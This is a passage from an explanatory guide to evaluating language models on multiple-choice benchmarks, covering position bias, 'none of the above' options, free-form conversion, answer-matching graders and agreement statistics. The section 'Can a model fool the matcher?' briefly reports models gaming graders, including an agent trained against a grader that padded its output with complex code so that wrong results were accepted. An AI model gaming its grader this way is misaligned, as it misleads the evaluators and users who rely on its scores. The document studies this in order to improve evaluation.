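Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both. In one of their questions, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". A model that works out from the symptoms that the patient only needs reassurance should choose NOTA when that option is missing, but one that picks whichever option looks most familiar will choose something else.

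But a model can also reason correctly and still avoid "None of the above" (NOTA). *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that repeatedly recalculated, trying to reach one of the listed numbers, when they should have chosen NOTA or "Something else". This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's. Elhady and colleagues cite educational research that found a similar reluctance in people. Including NOTA lowered examinees' confidence and led them to avoid that option even when it was right.

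Weaker models can almost completely avoid choosing "none of the above" (NOTA). In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose NOTA only 3.2% of the time when it was correct, and mostly picked well-known names instead. The position of NOTA in the list doesn't seem to be the reason. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested a video question-answering model with NOTA in each of the four positions, and the model failed to detect missing answers in all of them.

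Unfamiliarity with the format can't be the whole explanation, however. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and other decision models on lists where NOTA was the only correct choice. When the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked NOTA 93% to 100% of the time. When they were the question's own distractors, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA but only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of human rights cases. These models are clearly able to use NOTA, but tempting distractors can stop them from picking it. A reasoning model might resist better, since these models write no chain of thought.

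Bedi's experiment can't separate the two explanations because it includes neither a version in which NOTA replaces a distractor nor one without options. An evaluator could run both versions on the same questions. If a model writes "reassurance" when it has no options but picks a drug when NOTA is right, its medical reasoning was sound and the list of options caused the error. If its accuracy also drops when NOTA replaces a distractor, the model tends to choose NOTA even when it is wrong.

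In Raman's data, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose NOTA on 58% of the questions where NOTA was correct and 6% of those where it was incorrect. When shown the question, then, the model chose NOTA too rarely.

Bedi's results are therefore good evidence that MedQA scores depend on giving the model a list that includes the correct answer, which someone describing symptoms to a chatbot won't do. They are much weaker evidence about how well the models reason. The sample is also too small to rank the two reasoning models, whose drops in score differ by only five questions.

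### Shuffling the options

A model that favours one answer position can gain marks when the correct answers are unevenly spread across positions, as the Ukrainian exam showed. This is a particular risk with machine-written questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place the correct answers unevenly when they write questions. As in a choices-only test, the solution is to put the correct answer in each position equally often and average the results.

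Shuffling the options removes luck from the score, but the model still sees the same options. It can substitute four prices into a problem in any order, so the options gap should stay about the same.

Comparing the total score before and after one shuffle is also a poor way to detect position bias. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 five-option questions and answers A to all of them. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the five positions, it will get about 20 right in either order, though not the same 20. The bias shows up only in how often the model picks each letter, or in how its accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer.

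Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The models answered 77 questions from a recent test and 1,037 from older ones, with the options in their original order and in one shuffled order. Accuracy didn't change significantly for any model, and the letters they chose didn't differ significantly from an even spread.

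| Model, on 1,037 questions | Original order | Shuffled order | Right only in original | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

The smallest model's result changed between right and wrong on 30% of the questions. Ku attributes this to randomness rather than position, and another of his experiments supports that explanation. In it, the same model answered each question five times and gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them.

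Other studies have found that reasoning makes position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this bias in four models with eight or nine billion parameters. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model favoured the opposite position. The paper suggests that the chain of thought may rationalise a preference for a position instead of correcting it.

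Both results can be right. Ku's strongest models answered nearly every question correctly, which leaves little for position to influence. The economic study measured preferences, such as risk tolerance, and position can easily change a choice between two options that are almost equally attractive. Its models were also small and reasoned because they were prompted to.

Stronger models can show position bias on hard comparisons too. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a version with a flaw added. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible biases. When a model was right in only one order, its explanation usually identified the added flaw, so these answers weren't just lucky guesses.

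A correlation between the length of a model's chain of thought and its position bias wouldn't prove that longer reasoning causes the bias, because the order of the options can itself change the length. In *Tampered ML*, several models thought for longer and were less confident when the original came second, even on items they got right in both orders. A better test would vary the thinking level while keeping the same set of orders.

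Reasoning may reduce position effects in other tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that moving the relevant document affected the performance of reasoning models less than that of ordinary ones. But finding a fact in documents is quite different from choosing a letter, so evaluators still need to test the effect of option order on the benchmark they are using.

Some researchers go further and give credit only if a model is right in every version of a question. Cocchieri and colleagues use seven versions: the standard one, one with the correct answer always at D, one with Roman numerals, one without labels, one with "none of the above", one that asks for the three wrong options, and one without any options. Random variation alone will lower such a score. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, would be right on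 all seven only about 70% of the time. Evaluators should first ask the same version seven times to see how much consistency to expect.

### More or harder distractors

Adding distractors makes blind guessing less successful but does much less to stop a reasoning model from using the options in other ways. Checking ten prices in the coat problem takes longer than checking four, but each check is just as easy. Extra distractors can also introduce new clues, as the trained classifier showed on MMLU-Pro.

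Harder distractors can also mislead models that know the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* first asked five small models questions without options, then kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. When the models saw the same questions with options, they chose correctly only 52.0% of the time, and 99.8% of their errors were names more popular than the right one. This multiple-choice score would greatly understate how well the models answer such questions without options.

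Scores on a benchmark with very tempting distractors may therefore be close to free-form accuracy only because two errors cancel, and they would still not reliably show which questions the model can answer. Good distractors also take a lot of work, since someone has to check that none of them is another right answer.

### Judging each option separately

A model given an ordinary list of options has to choose one even if it would reject them all, and its confidence may be little help in detecting this. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested decision models on lists with no right answer and no "none of the above" (NOTA) option. Their mean confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets.

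An evaluator can instead show one option at a time, each in a separate conversation, and ask whether it correctly answers the question. The model gets the mark only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. It can't compare options, answer by elimination or pick the one closest to its own answer. Guessing also helps much less, because a model that flips a coin for each of four options gets all four right only 6.25% of the time.

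Small errors add up quickly under this rule. If a model accepts the key with probability t and wrongly accepts each distractor with probability f, and the judgements are independent, its expected score is

t(1 − f)^(k − 1)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the model judges 90% of options correctly but scores only 66% on questions with four options and 35% on questions with ten. The evaluator could instead mark the model correct if it gives the right option the highest confidence. This is more lenient, but the model is again choosing among the options, so it again has a 1/k chance of guessing correctly.

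Judging each option separately doesn't prevent substitution, since a model shown only £80 can still check whether it leads to £72. The format also fails on questions that ask for the best option, because a reasonable second choice may deserve a yes when judged alone.

Chandak and colleagues tested a format of this kind on mathematics problems. It lowered accuracy to about the level of free-form answers, but results on individual questions often differed between the two formats. A developer might therefore use it to estimate average accuracy, but could not rely on it to find out what to fix.

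Cocchieri's team asked models to select all the wrong options, which is a different test. The models still see the whole list, so they can find the correct answer in the usual way and then name the other three.

### Requiring a correct justification

A model can also answer a question correctly by luck or through faulty reasoning. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* (2025), a workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, required models to choose the right answer and justify their decision on each option. The researchers tested 21 models from three families on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 points lower than when only the final answer counted.

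Requiring a sound justification as well as a correct choice can only lower a score, so the size of the drop means little unless the grader's accuracy is known. Suppose a model chooses correctly 80% of the time and always gives a sound justification for its correct choices. If the grader wrongly rejects 15% of those justifications, the score falls to 68%, a 12-point drop that is within the reported range. Evaluators should therefore have experts grade a sample of justifications and report how often the automatic grader rejects good ones and accepts bad ones.

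The grading rule must also specify what counts as a correct justification. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, checks whether the model gave an explanation, whether its reasoning was correct and whether its answer followed from that reasoning. The third check can't replace the second. Of the explanations models gave without being asked, the grader judged 93% consistent with the answer but only 56% correct.

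Ku used a more detailed rule for the LSAT, which has official explanations for every option. A chain of thought earned one point for each option it judged correctly, and another if its reason matched the official one, for a maximum of ten. Chains that ended in the right answer averaged 89% of the points, compared with 47% for those that ended in a wrong one. Few benchmarks come with explanations this detailed, and without them the grader has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject.

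A model's choice of option can disagree with its written justification. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark, describes cases where a model chose the right option but gave an explanation that didn't fit it, and others where the model's open answer contained a reasonable hypothesis but it picked a flawed option. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either problem is.

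Requiring a justification also leaves the options visible. A model that found £80 by substituting the options into the problem can present that calculation as a valid justification, and it would deserve the mark under any of these rules. The requirement suits claims about whether a model can explain its choices, for example to a student reviewing an exam. It is less useful for predicting how often the model will find the answer without the options.

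### Choosing a repair

The best of these formats for predicting free-form performance make the model commit to an answer before it sees the options and don't let it reason again afterwards. The others are more useful for studying how a model uses the options.

| Repair | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost or main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first, then choose in one token | Substitution and second attempts | Guessing and choosing the nearest option | Needs control over the model's second reply, and the program may misread the letter |
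| Reason first, then reason over the options | Little, for reasoning models | Most uses of the options | A second round of reasoning to pay for |
| Reason first, then have another model match the answer | All use of the options by the tested model | Matching errors | A second model, and people to check a sample |
| "None of the above" as the key in 1/k of questions | Recognising the key, and careless elimination | Substitution wherever the key remains | Models may avoid or overuse it, and best-answer questions don't fit |
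| Shuffle the options | Luck from the position of the key | Every other use of the options | One extra run per order |
| More or harder distractors | Blind guessing | Substitution and clues in the wording | Distractors that are also right, or that mislead models that know the answer |
| Judge each option separately | Elimination, comparison and choosing the nearest option | Substitution | k runs per question, and small errors add up |
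| Require a correct justification | Marks for lucky or badly reasoned choices | Help from the options during reasoning | A grader that may reject good justifications |

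## Removing the options and grading free-form answers

An evaluator can also stop a model from using the options by not showing them. The stem becomes an open question, and the key becomes a *reference answer* for grading what the model writes. Grading these answers gives the free-form accuracy needed to calculate the options gap. But many questions make no sense without their options, and a right answer can take many forms, which makes it difficult to grade.

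### Converting a benchmark

A full conversion has six steps:

1. Set aside questions that depend on their options.
2. Check that each remaining question has only one right answer, and that the key gives it.
3. Rewrite the questions that can be saved and drop the others.
4. Collect free-form answers with reasoning on, using the settings named in the claim.
5. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
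6. Have people grade a random sample of answers without seeing the automatic grades.

The cheapest way to find questions that depend on their options is to search for telltale phrases, as Raman's team did with MMLU. This can remove good questions. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, used such a filter and gave this MMLU-Pro question as an example of what it removes:

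> Which of the following is the body cavity that contains the pituitary gland?

An evaluator can easily turn a multiple-choice question about the pituitary gland's location into a free-form one by asking "Which body cavity contains the pituitary gland?", with "the cranial cavity" as the reference answer. A grader should accept "the space inside the skull" and reject "the chest cavity". "The dorsal cavity" is harder to grade because it is the larger space that includes the cranial cavity. The evaluator should decide before grading whether a true but less specific answer counts.

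A phrase search can also miss questions that can't be converted. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The answer key lists six, including histones and the Golgi apparatus. A biologist could leave out histones, add lysosomes and still be right, but the answer wouldn't match the key. Asking for a single component instead would make it a different question. The question is doubtful even as multiple choice, because another option lists centrioles, lysosomes and microtubules, which bacteria normally lack too.

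A language model can make a better first selection, but people still need to read the questions it selects. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on whether they could be answered without the options, and kept the 5,500 or so that scored at least 8. Two people then read 800 of these and agreed that only 493 were specific enough and had a single answer.

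Errors in the questions also affect comparisons between models. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues removed questions with writing flaws from 12 benchmarks, and the ranks of ten models shifted by up to two places. Removing the same number of questions at random caused smaller shifts.

Language models can do the rewriting too, but a model that sees the answer key may reveal the answer in the question, as in "Which cavity inside the skull contains the pituitary gland?" *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs the model not to add hints or new terminology, and to leave the final sentence alone if it already works as an open question. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) adds a check by two reviewers, with a third decision if they disagree, and drops the source question if a rewrite fails three times. This procedure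 was designed for training data but would suit a benchmark equally well.

Some questions remain partly closed after their options are removed. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes questions whose options are combinations of numbered statements, such as "1 and 3". The researchers removed the combinations and asked models to list all the correct statements. With this and other changes, they could alter 68% of the original exam questions. Because the model still chooses from listed statements, evaluators should report results on such questions separately from free-form accuracy.

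### Four ways to grade

*Exact matching* accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference, usually after a program has removed differences such as capitalization. *Symbolic checking*, which Raman's team used for some answers, tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal. In *answer matching*, a language model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. The table applies these methods to the coat problem, where the reference answer is 80.

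| Reply | Exact matching | Symbolic checking | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 72/0.9 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| eighty pounds | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 79.20 | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on the rounding rule |

A *judge without a reference* is a language model that is given only the question and the reply. It has to work out whether £80 is right, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

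Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared it with human grades on 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). A looser rule, which accepted any reply containing the reference text, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

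Even a multiple-choice letter can be hard for a program to extract. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) finds that, on benchmarks with images, changing only the rule for unreadable replies moved accuracy by up to 22 points. The rule made no difference for models that always gave a clean letter.

Symbolic checking also tends to be too strict. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had people judge 168 answers on which a symbolic checker and the reasoning model o3 disagreed. o3, which had the reference answer to compare against, was right in 158 cases. The answers were complex objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, and the figure covers only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combines the two methods by running a symbolic checker first and sending only the answers it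 rejects to a language model.

Answer matching needs written rules for borderline cases. Chandak's prompt requires a reply to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the reverse. A numerical reply must differ from the reference by less than 1% of the average of the two. That rule narrowly rejects £79.20 for the coat and would accept £79.50. The prompt also tells the matcher to judge only whether the reply matches the reference, not whether it is correct. Schmidt likewise forbade the matcher in *ActuBench* to solve the problem again or argue for another answer.

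### The human-grading study

Chandak's team tested answer matching in July 2025 by comparing automatic grades with human ones. They drew 800 questions, balanced across subjects, from the MMLU-Pro questions that passed DeepSeek's filter. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B (with thinking on) each answered 200 of them. All four models also answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, which gave another 792 answers. The models could reason freely but had to put the final answer between tags, and only that part was graded.

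Two of the researchers independently graded the answers on a scale of 1 to 5, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one right answer. The results below cover the questions that met both criteria: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

The graders compared each answer with the reference answer because many of the questions were outside their expertise. Their grades therefore measure whether an answer matches the reference. If the reference is wrong, a matcher can agree perfectly with the graders and still mark a correct answer wrong.

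To compare the methods, the team used *Scott's π*, which measures how much more often two graders agree than they would by chance. Let P_o be the share of answers on which they agree, and m the average of the shares that each marks correct. Two graders who each marked answers correct at random with probability m would agree with probability

P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

and Scott's π is

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

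It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives figures from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compared a language model's grades with human grades for GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation.

| Percent of answers | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Model: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
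| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The graders agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. The average share marked correct is (62.1 + 72.0)/2, or about 67%, so P_e is 0.558 and π is (0.883 − 0.558)/(1 − 0.558), or about 0.74. A grader that marked every answer correct would still agree with people 72% of the time, but its π would be −0.16.

Scott's π doesn't show which way a grader errs. In this example, the model's grades put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, almost ten points below the human figure. If the 0.9 and the 10.8 were swapped, π would be the same, but the model's grades would put accuracy almost ten points above the human figure. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole table. Many studies use a similar measure, Cohen's κ, which is also 0.74 here. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because κ rises as the two graders differ more in how often they mark answers correct, even if their level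 of agreement stays the same.

### What the study found

The team first tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. A symbolic checker could determine whether each free-form answer was correct, and another group had already made a multiple-choice version of the benchmark.

| Method | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
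| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text | 0.07 |

A very small model that was given the reference answer graded much better than a model hundreds of times its size that wasn't. The likelihood method did worst, probably in part because it gave the model no chance to reason.

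The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. A matcher grades the same free-form reply that the symbolic checker graded, whereas a multiple-choice answer comes from a separate run. Two free-form runs would also disagree sometimes, and the study doesn't report how often. But random variation should turn about as many right answers into wrong ones as the reverse, and in 85% of the disagreements the model chose the right option but had failed to produce the answer in free form. Random variation can therefore account for at most about 30% of the disagreements.

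On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent DeepSeek and Llama models given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Models grading without a reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least. When the strongest models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct, so removing the reference made grading too generous.

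Removing the options lowered the models' accuracy on the GPQA Diamond subset by over 20%, and the best model scored 60% without them. A benchmark that looks nearly solved as multiple choice can therefore still distinguish between models without the options. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may differ for current ones.

Aggarwal's team reported smaller drops on SuperGPQA questions in mathematics and engineering, from 69.1% to 62.9% for o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. But they also report 62.9% and 55.6% as the models' scores on their full benchmark, which includes questions from three other sources. The scores with and without options may therefore come from different questions, in which case the differences aren't true options gaps.

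### Changed rankings and costs

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models in both formats. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably in the rankings when the options were removed. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The team suggests that these commercial models rose because developers had optimised them for chat. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it.

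With only 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of more than four points, so models with similar scores may swap ranks by chance. Some of the changes were statistically significant, though. Rankings also changed on the full, unfiltered benchmarks. Switching the matcher between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B produced no significant changes.

Removing the options doesn't always change how models rank. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever of three graders scored the free-form answers, although average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them. The ranking is more likely to stay the same when there are few models and their scores are far apart, so a buyer choosing between two close models has more reason to run the free-form version.

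Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost came from the replies of the models being tested, and the matcher added little. All 17 models wrote longer replies when they saw options, often because they solved the problem first, found that their answer wasn't listed, and then tried again or went through the options in turn.

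Human work costs more. Grading MMLU-Pro took about a minute per question, so each grader would have needed about 13 hours for the 800 answers. GPQA Diamond took about five minutes per question, including all four answers, or more than 16 hours in total. An evaluator who reuses the published subsets doesn't have to choose questions, but still needs people to check the matcher on new models' answers.

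### Tests of newer matchers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as matchers, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions against the reference answers. Varying the prompt length and reasoning effort gave 60 combinations of model and settings, which averaged 96.5% accuracy. The models were as accurate at low reasoning effort as at medium.

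That average overstates the matchers' accuracy, because their own grades largely determined which grades counted as correct. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations gave an answer the same grade, that grade was treated as correct, and the researchers graded only the remaining 47 answers by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 answers, so none could be marked wrong on those. On the other 171, average accuracy works out to about 88%.

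The matchers also differed in the kind of error they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define *leniency* as the share of a matcher's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. If two matchers are each wrong on 3.5% of answers but differ by that much in leniency, their scores for the same model will differ by about four points. Evaluators should therefore use one matcher for all the models they compare, and report the matcher and its prompt.

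Other recent comparisons with human graders are encouraging. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had two people grade 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Cohen's κ was 0.97 between Gemini and one person, 0.93 between Gemini and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. Agreement was highest in mathematics, and Gemini didn't appear to favour its own answers over GPT-4o's.

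In *Wrong and More Confident*, two models from different companies graded answers to economics exam questions against the reference answers and worked solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected six of the 1,491 answers that Grok 4.3 marked correct. The result therefore hardly depended on which model did the grading, but both could have made the same mistakes.

A matcher can agree well with the reference and still misjudge whether answers are correct. Feng's team had people research the correct answers to search-engine and trivia questions instead of relying on the supplied references. A DeepSeek model given only the references accepted about 3% of wrong answers but rejected about 20% of correct ones, often because the references were incomplete. Giving the grader facts retrieved from Wikipedia when an answer didn't match the reference cut the average penalty on correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08 points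 out of 1, but raised the average credit for wrong ones from 0.03 to 0.07.

If people have checked a sample, an evaluator can extend the earlier correction for a strict grader to one that also accepts some wrong answers. Let s be the share of correct answers that the matcher rejects, l the share of wrong answers it accepts, and A′ the accuracy it reports. The true accuracy is then

A = (A′ − l) / (1 − s − l)

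If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones, a reported accuracy of 57% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 70%. Grading errors should be less common on converted exam questions if the evaluator has kept only those with one right answer, but the error rates need to be measured for each benchmark.

An evaluator can also test a matcher on answers whose correct grades are known. *SanSi* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way, and it accepted all 9,144 answers identical to a reference and rejected all 499 that the researchers had moved to a different question. These cases are easy, so they can reveal a broken prompt or program but not poor judgement on borderline answers.

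### Can a model fool the matcher?

A model could hedge by giving both £80 and £90 as the price of the coat, and the matcher might accept the reply because one of them is right. Chandak's prompt may encourage this, since it allows a reply to include "additional possible correct answers" but instructs the matcher not to judge correctness. *SanSi* adds a "hedged" grade for replies that give several candidates, one of them right, and counts these replies as wrong.

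Khatore and colleagues tried to game matchers by having models write longer answers, give vague or multiple answers when unsure, or state the right answer first and contradict it later. None of these strategies generally raised scores, and most lowered them. Matchers that could only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect" were harder to game than those that could give partial credit. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, a very small matcher that gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and sometimes marked every answer correct.

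This is only weak evidence that a determined attempt to fool the matcher would fail, because the team used fixed prompts and didn't refine them against the matcher. In their example of a vague answer, the model left out the one number the question asked for, so the low grade was unsurprising.

A matcher is far more likely to be exploited when a model is trained against it. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the grading model to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside free-form ones, since a model that does well only when a language model grades it would look suspicious.

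### The questions that are left

Converting a benchmark to free-form answers changes its mix of subjects as well as its format. Fewer than half of MMLU-Pro's questions passed Chandak's automatic filter, and people accepted 62% of the sample they read, so only around 30% of the benchmark would pass both steps. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced by subject. Law, psychology and history lost the most, and the remaining questions lean towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers.

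A free-form score on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence about legal knowledge, even if the matcher grades perfectly. Rewriting questions instead of dropping them would keep some of these subjects in the benchmark. Reporting each subject separately also helps, since a single average would hide the shift.

Many good questions have several right answers. If the evaluator can list them all, the matcher can accept any of them. Otherwise, the matcher will mark some right answers wrong. Some answers are easier to check directly than to match against a reference. For example, if the task is to give any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a short program can look for the loop, but deciding whether a large network has the same structure as the reference can be very hard. Translations, summaries and computer programs need other forms of grading, such as a list of criteria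 or a set of tests.

### The case for constructed and explained answers

In 2025, Balepur and colleagues drew on education research to argue for free-form questions, which they call *constructed-response* questions, as teachers do. Their main reason is that most people use language models to produce answers rather than to choose between them.

They also argue that multiple-choice questions mostly test whether someone can recall, understand or apply knowledge. It is hard to write ones that require analysis, evaluation or the creation of something new. This is a good reason to write new open questions but a weaker reason to convert old multiple-choice questions, because a question about the location of the pituitary gland still tests recall after its options are removed.

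Asking for short answers also doesn't fix a questionable answer key. One commonsense question in their paper asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", and the key is "accomplished", although people rated another option as more plausible. Without the options, a matcher would still mark "relieved" wrong.

For such questions, Balepur and colleagues propose that models choose an option and explain the choice. A good explanation could then earn partial credit even if the choice differs from the key. An explanation could also expose a contradiction, such as when a model chooses "fuel" to describe heat, light and sound but explains that all three are forms of energy. The model still sees the options, so this doesn't replace a free-form test. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that graders would need reliable ways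 to judge whether an explanation is true, convincing and faithful to the model's actual reasons.

### Benchmarks that mix formats

Newer benchmarks often combine multiple-choice and short-answer questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions from experts in over a hundred subjects. 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short answer. The benchmark calls the short-answer questions "exact-match", but o3-mini grades them by answer matching, so a fraction can match an equivalent decimal. Contributors had to write questions with one short, verifiable answer and supply a full solution, which avoids much of the work of converting multiple-choice questions to free-form ones.

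*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), whose questions are meant to be easy for people, uses one grading prompt for several kinds of answer. Under this prompt, "(B)" counts as B, "ten" as 10 and "180 minutes" as three hours. If the reference answer is a list of requirements, such as a reply of exactly ten words, the model's answer must meet them all. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a system for running many benchmarks, keeps a separate grading method for each. It compares answer letters for GPQA Diamond and uses a language model to grade SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

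Mixing formats makes a single average harder to interpret. On Humanity's Last Exam, blind guessing could raise the total score by up to 4.8 points through the multiple-choice questions (20% of the 24% of questions in that format), but by almost nothing through the rest. GPT-4o scored only 2.7% overall at the benchmark's release. Scores that low were possible because the organisers had selected multiple-choice questions on which leading models did worse than chance. A later model could gain several points by returning to chance on those questions, without being able to produce any more correct answers itself. Reporting the two formats separately would make this visible, but the difference between the scores wouldn't be an options gap, because the two parts contain different questions.

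## Checking the score against performance in use

Even when a model reasons and writes its own answers, a benchmark consists of exam questions. Each one contains all the facts needed to answer it, and the evaluator sends it to the model exactly as written. A pharmacist asking about a drug interaction may forget to mention the patient's kidney disease, misread the reply or need to ask a follow-up question. To learn how much these differences matter, an evaluator has to measure performance in conditions closer to the intended use and compare it with the benchmark score.

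### Choosing an outcome

The outcome should come from the claim the evaluator wrote down at the start. For the hospital pharmacists, it could be how often a pharmacist using the model reaches an answer that a panel of experts accepts. The experts shouldn't know which model the pharmacist used, and a second group of pharmacists should work without a model, to show how much the model adds. It is easier to measure the model's own accuracy on a random sample of logged questions, using the product's database and thinking level, but this doesn't show what pharmacists do with the replies.

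The evaluator should measure several models on both the benchmark and the outcome. Testing a single model can show that the score is too high, but not whether models with higher scores do better in use. The results below are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Outcome in use | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| B | 84% | 69% | 15 |
| C | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| D | 71% | 52% | 19 |
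| E | 63% | 48% | 15 |

This benchmark is a poor guide to the level of performance, since its scores are 18 points too high on average. It is a good guide to the ranking. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only A and B change places here, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A buyer who picked the top scorer would get the second-best model and lose three points. A hospital that needed 80% accuracy and trusted the scores of A and B would make a much worse mistake.

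### When people use the model

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared benchmark scores with the results of people using the same models on the same questions. They paid people to answer 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning after chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each model alone in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it saw the question and options with no format instructions, so it was free to reason.

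When the models could reply only with a letter, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 points. The average difference was 10 points when the models could write freely. The study doesn't measure the effect of showing answer options, because the models saw them in both tests and the people saw them too.

GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone in free text. With people using them, its lead shrank to nine points, or to five if people had first tried the question themselves. A buyer deciding whether GPT-4o was worth a higher price could have reached a different conclusion after seeing the smaller lead.

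Only 34% of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question almost word for word, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer. Some users gave wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. In those conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% and no clear answer 43%. Users had often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by leaving out a number. A language model labelled the conversations, so these shares are approximate.

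People could also make up for a model's mistakes. On questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone but its user got right, the model had given the correct answer in a little under half of the conversations. In the rest, the user chose correctly even though the model hadn't found the answer. A benchmark score can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate what people achieve with a model.

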